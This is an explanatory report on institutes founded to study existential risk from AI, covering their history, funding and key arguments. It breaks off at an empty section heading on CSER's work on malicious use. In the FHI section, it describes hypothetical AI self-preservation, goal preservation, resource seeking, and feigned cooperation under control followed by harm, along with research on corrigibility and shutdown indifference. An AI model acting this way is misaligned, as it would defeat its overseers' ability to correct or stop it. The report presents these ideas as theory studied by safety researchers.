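# Institutes founded to study existential risk from AI: their purposes, agendas and funding

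## What these institutes are and when they were founded

Since 2000, philosophers, computer scientists and a few technology entrepreneurs have set up a small number of institutes to study whether advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control, and how to prevent it. The best known began inside universities: the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, which opened in 2005 and closed in 2024; the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge; and the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley. Others are outside universities, including the oldest, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). All of them started small, and even FHI had only about 40 staff at its largest. Yet much of the vocabulary people now use to discuss the dangers of AI comes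 from these institutes and the circles around them.

### Existential risk and related terms

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who later founded FHI, supplied the standard definition of existential risk. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) sorts risks by scope (personal, local or global) and by intensity (endurable or terminal). The theft of a car is personal and endurable, a genocide is local and terminal, and the thinning of the ozone layer is global but endurable. Existential risks are both global and terminal, meaning that a bad outcome "would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

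This definition covers extinction but is not limited to it. Bostrom has a separate category, the "crunch", for cases in which human life continues but permanently loses its potential to develop further. A lasting loss of control to machines could qualify even if most people survived it. The definition also relies on subjective probability, meaning the best estimate available when people have to decide. Bostrom counts the first atomic bomb test as an existential risk because some people feared at the time that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, although physicists now know that it could not have. Researchers who study machines that nobody has built yet need some such notion of risk, because they have no past cases from which to compute a frequency.

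Global catastrophic risk is the wider term, covering any risk of serious harm on a world scale, whether or not it threatens extinction. Examples include a world war fought with conventional weapons and a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan, which Bostrom does not class as existential because humanity could recover. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, criticizes this standard for setting the bar needlessly high and demoting mass suffering. Bostrom did write that "endurable" does not mean acceptable. That answers the charge of callousness but leaves open the question of priorities, since a researcher who ranks dangers by whether humanity could recover will put many terrible events second.

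The institutes do not all define existential risk in the same way. The University of Cambridge's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk* says that CSER studies both existential and global catastrophic risks, and describes an existential risk as one that threatens the existence of the entire species. This is narrower than Bostrom's definition, which also includes cases where humanity survives with its prospects ruined.

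Superintelligence means an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. The idea is older than any of the institutes. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good predicted an "ultra-intelligent machine" that would design still better machines, setting off an "intelligence explosion". Good thought human survival depended on building such a machine. CSER's founders wondered whether the technology might instead end the species, according to the University of Cambridge's announcement of the planned centre. Bostrom had already put "badly programmed superintelligence" fourth in his rough ranking of ways intelligent life might suddenly end. In his example, people ask a machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked.

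The machine in that story carries out its instruction but is not aligned. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its designers or users actually want. AI governance is the study and design of the rules, institutions and agreements that steer how people build and use AI. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), a history of FHI by one of its longest-serving researchers, explains that the institute took up governance as well as alignment because even a complete technical solution would leave the problem of getting developers to adopt it.

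Two movements also recur in the institutes' history, effective altruism and longtermism. Effective altruism uses evidence and argument to find the most effective ways of doing good, and it has supplied much of the institutes' money and staff. Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority of our time. On this view existential risk is especially grave, because a disaster that cuts off humanity's future would harm every later generation as well as the present one. People can also worry about AI without being longtermists. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, puts the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade above 50 per cent, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Safety Leader Halts Retirement Savings, Fearing Technology Could Wipe Out Humanity*. Many researchers reject this personal estimate, but anyone who accepts it has reason enough to worry for the sake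 of people alive today.

### What a research centre is

A university research centre is a group formed around a subject, often one that fits no single discipline. It usually has few permanent posts, and its researchers are hired on fixed terms and paid from outside grants. It answers to a host faculty or department, which has a say over appointments and handles the accounts.

Oxford established FHI for an initial three years with outside money, and the Faculty of Philosophy hosted it. Sandberg recalls that in the early years it had three salaried researchers besides the director, and that members of the wider faculty sat on the panels that appointed them. Contracts ran for two or three years, and perhaps 30 per cent of the people hired were offered an extension. Sandberg defends this practice on the grounds that a university can hardly dismiss anyone, so short contracts let the institute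 take chances on unusual candidates. FHI's first major project was an EU-funded study of the ethics of human enhancement, and the need for grants sometimes led members to work on less relevant topics.

The other centres are set up similarly. The University of Cambridge's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER)* lists mostly research associates and programme and project managers as staff, along with an assistant professor. CHAI opened with a five-year grant from one main funder. Such centres get their standing from senior academics who already hold secure posts, such as Huw Price, who held a chair of philosophy when he co-founded CSER, and Stuart Russell, who was a professor of computer science at Berkeley when he started CHAI.

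Founding dates are somewhat imprecise. In 2012, Cambridge announced a proposal for CSER. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, its founding executive director, then had to secure funding and recruit the research team, according to his profile at CRASSH, Cambridge's research centre for the arts, social sciences and humanities.

An independent non-profit employs its own staff and answers to its own board rather than to a university faculty, but it cannot award degrees and has to build its own academic reputation. MIRI is a 501(c)(3), an American legal form that lets donors deduct their gifts from taxable income. GovAI began as a programme within FHI and left the university in 2021 to become an independent non-profit.

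### Which institutes count

This report covers institutes whose founding purpose was, or explicitly included, studying the risk of human extinction or loss of control from AI. It excludes AI companies' safety teams, government testing bodies, and the many AI ethics centres that deal only with present harms.

MIRI is harder to classify because, by its own account, it began in 2000, as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, to speed up progress towards smarter-than-human AI. It says that its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky concluded between 2000 and 2003 that aligning such a system would be a problem. The founders wanted to build this AI, but they were concerned with its goals almost from the start. Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* gives the mission on the institute's tax forms for 2000 to 2006 as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence".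 *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, Yudkowsky's announcement that the institute could take deductible donations, explains "Friendly AI" as the design of goals for benevolence and lists it among the subjects under study.

On its first website, in October 2005, FHI promised to study how technology might transform the human condition, without singling out AI. Existential risk was a central interest of its founder, and AI was among the risks that most worried its members, but AI became a main research topic only around 2011. The Leverhulme Centre, which grew out of CSER, has the weakest claim to having been founded to study existential risk from AI, because it studies the opportunities of AI as well as the dangers.

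| Institute | Place | Founders | Year | Legal form | Stated purpose | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | Berkeley, California | Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins | 2000 | Non-profit, 501(c)(3) | At first to create "Friendly" AI; now to help prevent extinction from superintelligence | Active; calls for a halt to AI development |
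| Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) | Oxford | Nick Bostrom | 2005 | University research institute | Big-picture questions for human civilisation | Closed on 16 April 2024 |
| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) | Cambridge, UK | Huw Price, Martin Rees, Jaan Tallinn | 2012 | University research centre | Study and mitigation of existential and global catastrophic risks | Active, within Cambridge's Institute for Technology and Humanity |
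| Future of Life Institute (FLI) | United States | Max Tegmark, Jaan Tallinn, Anthony Aguirre, Viktoriya Krakovna, Meia Chita-Tegmark | 2014 | Non-profit | Reducing extreme risks from transformative technologies | Active |
| Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence | Cambridge, UK, with partner universities | Huw Price and colleagues | 2016 | University research centre | Opportunities and challenges of AI | Active, within the same Cambridge institute as CSER |
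| Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) | Berkeley, California | Stuart Russell | 2016 | University research centre | Ensuring that AI systems benefit humans | Active |
| Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) | Oxford at its founding | Allan Dafoe | 2017 | University programme; independent non-profit since 2021 | Research on AI governance | Active |
| LawZero | Montréal | Yoshua Bengio | 2025 | Non-profit | Building AI that is safe by design | Active and expanding |

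The two Cambridge centres have been part of the university's Institute for Technology and Humanity since it launched in November 2023, along with a third centre, on human-inspired AI. LawZero, the newest of the eight, came out of Mila, the AI research institute in Québec that Bengio also founded. In September 2026 the Canadian technology news site BetaKit reported that LawZero would open an office in Berlin.

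A fairly small circle of people founded most of the eight institutes in the table. Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, helped start both CSER and the Future of Life Institute, and Price helped start both Cambridge centres. Ó hÉigeartaigh came to CSER from FHI, where he had been the administrator, and GovAI was once FHI's largest team. Agreement among the institutes is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if each had come to the subject independently.

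### Why universities took up the subject between 2005 and 2016

In 2002 Bostrom was surprised by how little systematic work existed on risks to the whole species. He suggested that the subject was neglected because the gravest risks came from technologies that people had only begun to understand, because it was speculative and crossed disciplines, and perhaps because people disliked thinking about it. Academic funding made the neglect worse because funders, as Sandberg observes, like topics with prestige, a track record, a clear target and a disciplinary home. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) had none of these when it started. It existed because one donor, the technology writer James Martin, paid for it and argued for it in Oxford.

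AI researchers were slow to help. Many doubted that there was any real science in AI safety, and FHI's staff began publishing at AI conferences partly to answer them. MIRI had been working since 2000, but it was a charity without university backing. The idea spread slowly, and the standard textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* by Russell and Peter Norvig, did not mention Friendly AI until its third edition, in December 2009.

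A university could give research on these risks respectability. Price argued in 2012 that if the risks were real, it was an additional danger that for "sociological reasons" they lay outside serious investigation, and he wanted Cambridge to give them "prominence and academic respectability". Open Philanthropy, a large funder since renamed Coefficient Giving, gave a similar reason in *UC berkeley — Center for human-compatible AI* (2016). It supported CHAI partly because an academic centre would help establish AI safety research as a field.

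The order in which the institutes were founded fits this account. Oxford's institute was led by a philosopher and hosted by a philosophy faculty. Seven years later, a philosopher, an astronomer and a software engineer proposed Cambridge's centre. The first centre of this kind founded by a leading AI researcher was CHAI, which opened after Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) had become a bestseller. CHAI's *UC Berkeley Launches Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence* (2016) dates the launch to 29 August 2016. Respectability cannot be the whole explanation, since none of the centres could have opened without donors willing to fund an unfashionable subject.

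### Where the institutes and their critics disagree

The institutes disagree about how far their work should differ from ordinary AI research. Russell's centre set out to change how engineers specify a machine's goals, which is a computer science problem, and LawZero is building its own AI system. MIRI worked on the technical problem for two decades and now holds that the only reasonable course is to stop AI development until someone has solved alignment. Some critics think the institutes should study other harms instead.

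Another question is who should fund the field, and whether a few donors with firm views about the future can do so without determining its findings.

A third dispute is over whether these institutes should be based at universities. Price wanted the authority of a university, but FHI's members came to feel that the university's rules were stifling them, and GovAI left to escape them.

People disagree about what the institutes have achieved. In its farewell statement, the Future of Humanity Institute noted with some pride that AI companies and government agencies now work on topics that once had only a marginal place in a philosophy department. MIRI, which says it played a central part in building the same field, judges that its efforts "failed to prevent the current emergency".

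## Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute: finding the most important questions first

Bostrom founded FHI to ask which questions matter most to humanity's future, because hardly anyone is paid to do so. Universities hire people to teach and extend established subjects. Bostrom wanted a small group, free of most academic duties, to look for important topics that other researchers had overlooked. Once the group had shown that progress on a topic was possible, it would draw others in, hand the topic over and look for the next one. Sandberg, who joined in January 2006, compares the method to raising seedlings in a greenhouse.

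### Why choose the questions first

The case for spending money this way depends on how much more some questions matter than others. FHI's researchers believed that in many fields a few actions matter far more than the rest, so the best option may be worth many times the second best. Adequate work on the right question then does more good than brilliant work on a middling one. Sandberg thinks the choice deserves effort worth up to half the difference in value between the best option and the next. That figure applies to someone who cannot tell the two options apart. Choosing at random, they would pick the worse one half the time, so their expected loss is half the difference, and finding out which is better is worth any effort below that amount.

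Toby Ord, a philosopher at FHI, showed that health programmes for poor countries differ in cost-effectiveness by many orders of magnitude, and that a donor who fails to set priorities could easily lose 99 per cent of the possible benefit. Health economists can measure those benefits, but nobody has comparable measurements for work on the far future, so FHI had to argue that the same pattern held there.

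In 2016 FHI wrote on its website that its questions should be important and unduly neglected, and that its researchers should have some idea of how to answer them or at least gain a useful insight. Without this last condition, the mission would have allowed almost any speculation. FHI also left worthy topics alone if other people were likely to take them up.

Researchers had no duty to teach and, over time, felt less pressure to publish in the usual journals, according to Tom Ough in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*. In the institute's first years, the need for grants limited this freedom. Bostrom told Ough that he looked for "brainpower especially" and a willingness to work where no clear method existed yet. The institute held very few planning meetings and covered its walls with whiteboards.

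A group that decides for itself what matters can decide badly, and freedom from ordinary academic pressure removes one of the checks on its judgement. Handing topics on to specialists elsewhere restored some of that check, because they could find the work useful or ignore it.

### How the stated goals changed

FHI rewrote its public mission many times. In October 2005 it aimed to become "humanity's best effort at understanding and evaluating its own long-term prospects". Two years later it added the aim of responding better to radical change. The 2008 and 2010 versions were blander. In the first, FHI promised excellent scholarship on "big-picture questions", and in the second, careful thinking about them. In 2011 FHI described itself on its website as the leading research centre on such questions and adopted the more practical goal of clarifying the choices that will shape humanity's long-term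 future.

At a strategy meeting that year, the members described FHI as "primarily about improving the future of humanity". In 2014 they noted that they should perhaps add "understanding". On its 2016 website, FHI wrote of shedding light on "crucial considerations" and working where it could make the greatest positive difference. By 2017 it had shortened its mission to a single sentence about what people can do now to ensure a long flourishing future. In 2020 it kept that idea and called itself unique and world-leading. This was the last version because FHI lost the ability to update its website in 2022.

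Sandberg thinks the institute's goals stayed fairly clear throughout. Its subject did stay clear, but its purpose moved from evaluating humanity's prospects towards improving them. None of these mission statements mentions AI.

### Macrostrategy and crucial considerations

Macrostrategy was FHI's name for studying how present actions affect humanity's long-term outcomes. FHI adopted the name late but had relied on the idea from the start. The institute assumed that people can study such outcomes with some rigour and learn something relevant to decisions, and it put much effort into finding out how far this was true.

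Much of the work was a search for crucial considerations, which are facts or arguments that radically change the expected value of different courses of action, as when a traveller realises that the map is upside down. Bostrom's 2003 paper on "astronomical waste" contains a good example. The argument begins with the ethical view that more well-being is better, whoever has it and whenever they live. The universe holds vast resources that could support happy lives, and every year they go unused is a loss. Humanity therefore seems to have a strong reason to develop technology and expand into space as fast as possible.

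The crucial consideration is that humanity might destroy itself first. Suppose a civilisation in space could last a billion years. A delay of a million years would take away a thousandth of that future, whereas cutting the chance of extinction by one percentage point would add a hundredth in expectation. The ethical view that seemed to justify haste is therefore a reason for care. The paper compares two quantities so different in size that even large errors in the estimates would not change the answer, a method FHI used often.

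Another such result turned attention from natural disasters towards technology. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall used the fossil record to put an upper limit on the rate at which natural hazards would drive humanity extinct. The limit was low enough to be strong evidence that the risks people create are larger. FHI's researchers had to be careful with such evidence, because people can only look back on a past in which their ancestors survived, which may make the world look safer than it was.

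Bostrom himself explored a weakness in this way of thinking. If the future is valuable enough, even a minute chance of saving it seems to outweigh any ordinary good. Someone who reasons this way could end up handing their wallet to anyone who promises a large enough reward, a problem philosophers call "Pascal's mugging". Sandberg acknowledges that it bears on whether research into exotic existential risks is rational at all. The problem matters less for AI if the risk is substantial, so the case for studying AI risk depends heavily on the arguments about how an advanced AI would behave.

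### From human enhancement to AI

For its first few years FHI worked mainly on the ethics of improving human abilities. Much of its early work came from a European project that ran from 2006 to 2008, for which the Oxford researchers studied ways of improving memory, attention and other mental abilities. They also studied whole brain emulation, which means copying the structure of a brain into software, and a 2007 workshop led to a technical roadmap in 2008. That year FHI held a conference on global catastrophic risk, which covered AI as one danger among several and included Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI among its speakers.

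By about 2010, FHI's work on enhancement was ending. The academic debate had settled into fixed positions, and the probable effect of enhancement over the coming years looked small compared with that of AI or a global catastrophe. FHI had spent much of its early effort on a question it later considered less important than others. This could be evidence against its method, because the institute chose a lesser question at first, or in favor of it, because the institute was able to drop that question.

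Bostrom began a book on existential risk in 2009, but the chapter on AI soon grew unmanageable because the dangers of a system that could improve itself were a larger subject than he had expected. A study group at the institute discussed drafts and wrote its own papers. In January 2011, an early manuscript circulated at FHI's first conference devoted to AI, where Demis Hassabis, whose company DeepMind was then new, gave a talk. FHI hired its first technical AI safety researchers, Stuart Armstrong in 2011 and Daniel Dewey in 2012.

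The chapter became *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* (2014). In Ough's summary, the book warns that creating superintelligent AI is likely to be humanity's final act, for good or ill. It also offers a framework for thinking about what such systems would do and how people might influence the outcome. Elon Musk and Bill Gates publicly praised the book.

FHI's funding rose after the book came out, and the institute grew from three salaried researchers besides Bostrom to about 40 staff shortly before the pandemic. In 2017 Allan Dafoe joined to set up the governance programme that later became GovAI. From 2018 a two-year scheme for young researchers brought in people who might otherwise have specialised too early, and the institute funded doctoral students in fields from law to zoology. A hiring freeze in 2020 stopped the growth, and by June 2022 the headcount was back to its 2017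 level.

### Why a very intelligent machine might be dangerous

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) gives two arguments against relying on the common expectation that a much more intelligent being would also be wiser and kinder. FHI's later work on AI safety took these arguments as a starting point.

The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out means to an end. An intelligent agent could look for the best way to cure a disease or to count the grains of sand on a beach, and its skill does not determine which it will want to do. High intelligence therefore does not guarantee goals that people would recognise as good.

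Bostrom adds some qualifications. A very simple system may lack the memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He also answers the objection that a sufficiently intelligent agent would discover moral truths and feel moved to obey them. Even if such truths exist, he replies, an agent might excel at planning but lack whatever faculty is needed to grasp them fully, or it might grasp them and still have a stronger desire that overrides them.

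The instrumental convergence thesis concerns what such agents would do on the way to their goals. It holds that certain intermediate aims help with almost any final goal, so that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom credits Stephen Omohundro, an American computer scientist, with pioneering the idea, and discusses five such aims:

- Self-preservation: an agent that still exists next year can do more for its goal next year.
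- Keeping its goals unchanged: an agent whose goal changes will stop working for the present one.
- Better thinking: improved reasoning usually leads to better decisions.
- Better technology: more efficient methods produce more of whatever the agent wants.
- More resources: matter, energy and computing power are useful for almost any project.

A modest goal does not necessarily remove the danger. An agent told to make exactly 32 paperclips could keep using resources to check that it had made 32, for as long as checking used up nothing it cared about. The thesis describes tendencies, and it has exceptions. An agent that can consult a reliable expert may have little use for more intelligence of its own, and one that faces equally powerful rivals may find that expanding is not worth it.

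Bostrom infers from the two theses together that people cannot safely rely on an agent that cooperates only because doing so serves its goal. Suppose a superintelligent system's only goal is to calculate the digits of pi. While people control its power supply, being helpful may be the best way to do this. If it later expects to calculate more digits by destroying humanity, it has a reason to do so, and its earlier good conduct gave no sign of this.

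Müller and Cannon (2021) object in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* that the standard argument uses the word "intelligence" in two senses. Vincent Müller knew the argument well, having organised AI conferences for FHI. The claim that a superintelligent system would escape human control requires general intelligence, meaning the whole range of human abilities at a higher level. The orthogonality thesis is about instrumental intelligence, the ability to achieve whatever goal one has. General intelligence includes the ability to reason about ethics and reflect on goals, so a machine that could outwit everyone should also be able to see that making paperclips does not justify killing people. If the two premises use "intelligence" in different senses, no conclusion follows from them.

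Häggström (2021) replies in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* that reflection needs a standard. A machine that wants paperclips can ask whether it ought to protect ecosystems instead, but at that point it can compare the two goals only by how many paperclips each would produce. Switching would normally mean fewer paperclips, so the machine keeps its original goal. It may understand human ethics perfectly well and still have no motive to adopt it.

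Häggström allows for exceptions. A more powerful machine might threaten to destroy every paperclip unless the first machine adopts a new goal, and promise it many paperclips if it does. The first machine would then change its goal because doing so would lead to more paperclips. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) distinguishes a strong form of the thesis from a weak one, using cases that depend on an agent's environment. Under the strong form, almost any goal can be combined with any level of intelligence in every environment, and such cases refute it. They don't refute the weak form, which requires only that each combination be possible in some environment.

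Häggström's reply succeeds for a machine that has one clear final goal and judges everything by it. He leaves part of the question open because objective moral truths might change the answer. He also doubts whether humans have final goals of this kind. The orthogonality thesis cannot settle whether real AI systems will have such goals, because that depends on how people build and train them.

*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people defend the orthogonality thesis as a claim about what is possible, then use it as if it showed that hostile AI is likely. Bostrom presents the thesis as a claim about possibility, but he adds that a machine with a simple goal would probably be easier to build than one with humanlike values, which is an engineering forecast that needs separate evidence.

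*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) raises a more recent objection, from biology. It argues that what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish, so evolved intelligence is never free of values and the paperclip story is highly unrealistic. Bostrom had partly anticipated this objection. He expected an alien shaped by evolution to have familiar motives concerning food, injury or offspring, but thought an artificial mind need not have any of them. A mind that has values could also still have ones that are bad for people.

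### Ways to keep AI under control, and Drexler's dissent

FHI's researchers worked on ways to remove any reasons an AI might have to resist correction, and on ways to make resistance impossible. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom studied how to isolate an "oracle", an AI that only answers questions. Armstrong also looked for ways to make an AI indifferent to certain facts, such as whether someone is about to switch it off. With colleagues at MIRI, he worked on corrigibility, the property of not resisting when people correct a system or shut it down. Others at FHI studied how a machine might learn what people value by observing their behaviour, or how a human overseer could step in while a machine learns by trial and error.

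Most of this research pictured AI as a single agent with a goal. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, had joined FHI in 2011 and questioned this picture in his report *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He argued that people often need particular things done, such as a translation or a design, and have little need for a system with goals of its own. As Sandberg summarises the report, companies are more likely to develop and value systems that resemble ordinary engineering products. An economy supplied by many such services could have the benefits of superintelligence without some of the dangers of a single powerful agent.

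Drexler could accept both of Bostrom's theses, and agree that an agent with a strange goal might be dangerous, while arguing that people can choose whether to build one. His argument then depends on developers' incentives rather than the nature of intelligence. Sandberg thinks that the report, written just before large language models became prominent, anticipated many later developments. Whether AI will continue to be provided mainly as services is less clear. A developer can make a language model that only answers requests much more like an agent by giving it tools and a long-term task. If customers pay more for a system that works without supervision, the incentives Drexler relied on could lead developers to build the agents he hoped to avoid.

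### A model of the race to build AI

Developers might also know how to build a safe AI but fail to do so because they are in a hurry. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of this problem, in which *n* teams each try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum *µ*, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions).

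Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability *c* minus its level of precaution *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The losers' precautions make no difference, because the first AI determines the outcome.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. "Racing to the Precipice" looks for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone.

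The calculation is simplest when no team knows any capability, even its own. All teams then choose the same safety level, and each has a 1 in *n* chance of winning. Suppose that one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*. Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*, and winning in place of a rival is worth *s* × *e* to it, so it gains *εse*/*µ*. In return it runs a higher risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which costs it *ε*/*n*. At equilibrium the gain equals the cost, and this gives

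*s* = *µ*/(*en*),

or *s* = 1 wherever the formula would give more than 1. The risk of disaster is 1 − *s*.

If *µ* = 2 and *e* = 1, capability can be worth up to two points, while dropping every precaution is worth one. With two teams, the formula gives *s* = 2/2 = 1, so both take full precautions and the risk is zero. With five teams, *s* = 2/5 and the risk of disaster is 60 per cent. With more rivals, each team is less likely to win by being careful, so it has less to lose by taking chances.

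If each team now knows its own capability but not the others', weak teams cut their precautions most, because they have little hope of winning otherwise. The most capable team still wins, and in this example its safety level is its capability divided by the number of teams. With two teams, the winner's capability averages 4/3, so its safety averages 2/3 and the risk is 33 per cent, rising to 67 per cent with five teams.

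If all capabilities are public, only the gap between the two leading teams matters. The leader can take precautions up to the point where the runner-up would gain by cutting its own and overtaking. That point is the lead divided by *e*, so when *e* = 1, a leader half a point ahead chooses a safety level of one half. A close race is therefore dangerous even between two very capable teams.

| Risk of disaster when *µ* = 2 and *e* = 1 | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
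|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams | 60% | 67% | 67% |

"Racing to the Precipice" reports the surprising result that information makes matters worse, and treats this as an information hazard, FHI's term for true information that can do harm. Ignorance is always safest in the model, but public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when precautions matter a great deal to the outcome and enmity is low.

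Less hostility always reduces the risk. If *e* falls from 1 to 0.5, the risk for five teams without information drops from 60 to 20 per cent. Adding teams usually increases the risk, but can reduce it when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters much more than haste. At *µ* = 4 and *e* = 0.5, the risk is 4.7 per cent with two teams and 4.0 per cent with five, because the winner of a larger field is less likely to be a weak team that took chances. Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust, merging projects and agreeing on common aims. They are more cautious about secrecy, since it can reduce trust.

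None of these percentages is an estimate of the real danger. The model assumes that precautions always reduce speed, that one winner settles everything, that every team dislikes every other equally and that teams reach the equilibrium. The paper suggests refinements, including different levels of enmity and uncertain knowledge of capabilities. In 2013 it described the case without information as close to reality, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Companies that publish test results are nearer to the case in which everyone can see who leads. The model is most useful for showing how a dangerous outcome can arise even though every team would prefer a safe AI.

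Dafoe's programme studied such problems on a larger scale, and his 2018 research agenda helped to define AI governance as a field. Among his colleagues, Jeffrey Ding examined China's AI capabilities and corrected several common beliefs about its competition with the United States. Cullen O'Keefe and others proposed a "windfall clause" for sharing the benefits of advanced AI widely, so that private companies would not keep them all. A report on malicious uses of AI, also from 2018, covered people who would do harm deliberately, whom the race model leaves out.

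### Asking experts when AI will arrive

The urgency of all this depended on when powerful AI might arrive. Bostrom had tried to estimate this from computer hardware in a 1997 paper, before FHI existed. He predicted that enough computing power for human-level AI would become available between 2004 and 2024. Hardware improved fairly predictably, but his estimate also depended on how much computation a brain performs, and better algorithms could make it wrong.

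FHI was also early in systematically surveying experts. Sandberg and Bostrom reported a first survey in 2011, and Müller and Bostrom published another survey of expert opinion in 2016. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed AI researchers in 2017 and published the results in 2018. Sandberg reports that Grace's respondents expected human-level AI within a few decades and gave more than a trivial probability to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction.

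Grace and colleagues repeated the survey in 2022 and 2023, and respondents expected human-level AI sooner each time. The 2023 survey, published in 2024 as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, is the latest that Sandberg lists. He advises against treating any of these results as reliable forecasts, because the experts agreed on little and there are good reasons to doubt both individual and average predictions. The changes between surveys support his caution. If the later respondents are right, the earlier ones predicted too late a date for human-level AI, although they knew the field as well as anyone at the time.

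## Cambridge's two centres: studying AI alongside other dangers and other effects

FHI's researchers spent more time on AI as they came to think it mattered more than other subjects. Two centres at Cambridge have kept a broader scope. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) studies AI together with pandemics, climate change, nuclear war and other extreme dangers, because its researchers think these have overlapping causes and remedies. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI) studies only AI, but covers present effects such as discrimination and loss of privacy as well as what far more capable systems might do later.

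### How CSER began

Huw Price, Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn announced CSER in November 2012, before they had premises or long-term funding. The announcement attracted a great deal of publicity, so for most of the following year the centre was well known but not yet fully established. Price soon approached FHI about applying jointly for research funding. FHI treated the new centre as a high priority, even though the two could have competed for scarce grants.

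In January 2013 the two groups asked the European Research Council to fund a project called "A New Science of Existential Risk". The grant would have paid for a five-year research programme at CSER. The applicants were Price, Rees, Bostrom and Partha Dasgupta, a Cambridge economist who works on sustainability and on what one generation owes the next. By the summer the proposal had passed two rounds of assessment, and the applicants were waiting for a final decision at the end of the year.

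Meanwhile the founders recruited an advisory board that other academics would take seriously, including Stephen Hawking, the statistician David Spiegelhalter, the geneticist George Church and the philosopher David Chalmers. CRASSH agreed to host the centre, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh became its part-time acting manager while still working at FHI. A seed donation from Tallinn paid for lectures, workshops, publicity and staff time for writing grant applications. Ó hÉigeartaigh hoped to hire a full research team in spring 2014 if the European bid succeeded, and expected a longer wait if it failed.

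### Why study the dangers together

In a progress report written after September 2019, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk listed four research areas: catastrophic biological risks, the global environment, AI, and the management of extreme technological risks in general. Its staff also wanted to develop ways of reducing the risks and to build a community of academics, technologists and policy-makers working on them.

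Feder (2026), in *Multidisciplinary teams seek ways to mitigate existential threats*, found that centres more commonly concentrate on a single danger, such as climate change or nuclear war. S. M. Amadae, the political scientist who directs CSER, gave Feder the example of food to defend the centre's broader approach. A volcanic eruption, climate change and a nuclear winter (cooling caused by smoke from burning cities blocking the sun) could each cause food shortages, so a measure that protects the food supply helps against all of them.

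Suppose, for illustration, that each of these disasters has a 1 per cent chance of causing a world famine in the next decade. Someone who studies only volcanoes sees a 1 per cent chance of needing a large food reserve and may decide that it costs too much. Someone who counts all three disasters sees a chance of almost 3 per cent, so the same reserve is worth nearly three times as much. Specialists who each assess one danger correctly can therefore all reject a precaution that the combined risk justifies.

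The dangers can also cause or worsen one another. Daniel Holz, a physicist who founded a similar laboratory at the University of Chicago, told Feder that people who worry about AI generally worry about "AI plus something else", and gave nuclear command and control as an example. Estimating the chance of an accidental war requires both a nuclear weapons specialist, who knows how few minutes a leader may have to judge a warning of attack, and an AI specialist, who knows how the software that produces the warning might fail.

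Matthew Connelly, a historian who became CSER's director in July 2023, argued in the University of Cambridge's *Ensuring technology benefits humanity* that people who deal with AI need to learn from the early years of nuclear weapons, but that governments still keep much of that history secret. He hoped to use machine learning on a database of declassified documents to find out whether millions of small pieces of information could reveal the larger picture.

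These arguments are weaker for the danger that most concerned FHI. A food reserve offers little protection from a superintelligent machine that people can no longer control, and the study of volcanoes has no counterpart to alignment research. FHI's reasoning about priorities is also a case against studying many dangers, because if one is much greater or more neglected than the others, a small centre does the most good by concentrating on it. The Cambridge approach makes more sense to someone who doubts that anyone can rank the dangers reliably, since a centre that studies several is less likely to miss the most important one.

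Not all of CSER's leaders have treated AI as the greatest danger. When Feder asked Rees for his worst nightmare, Rees named an engineered pandemic and a breakdown of the world's electricity and internet networks. Connelly planned a history of the end of the world with chapters on nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and apocalyptic movements, but none on AI. The centre has also employed critics of its own field, including Luke Kemp, a co-author of the paper "Democratising Risk".

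### Malicious use and other research on AI at CSER

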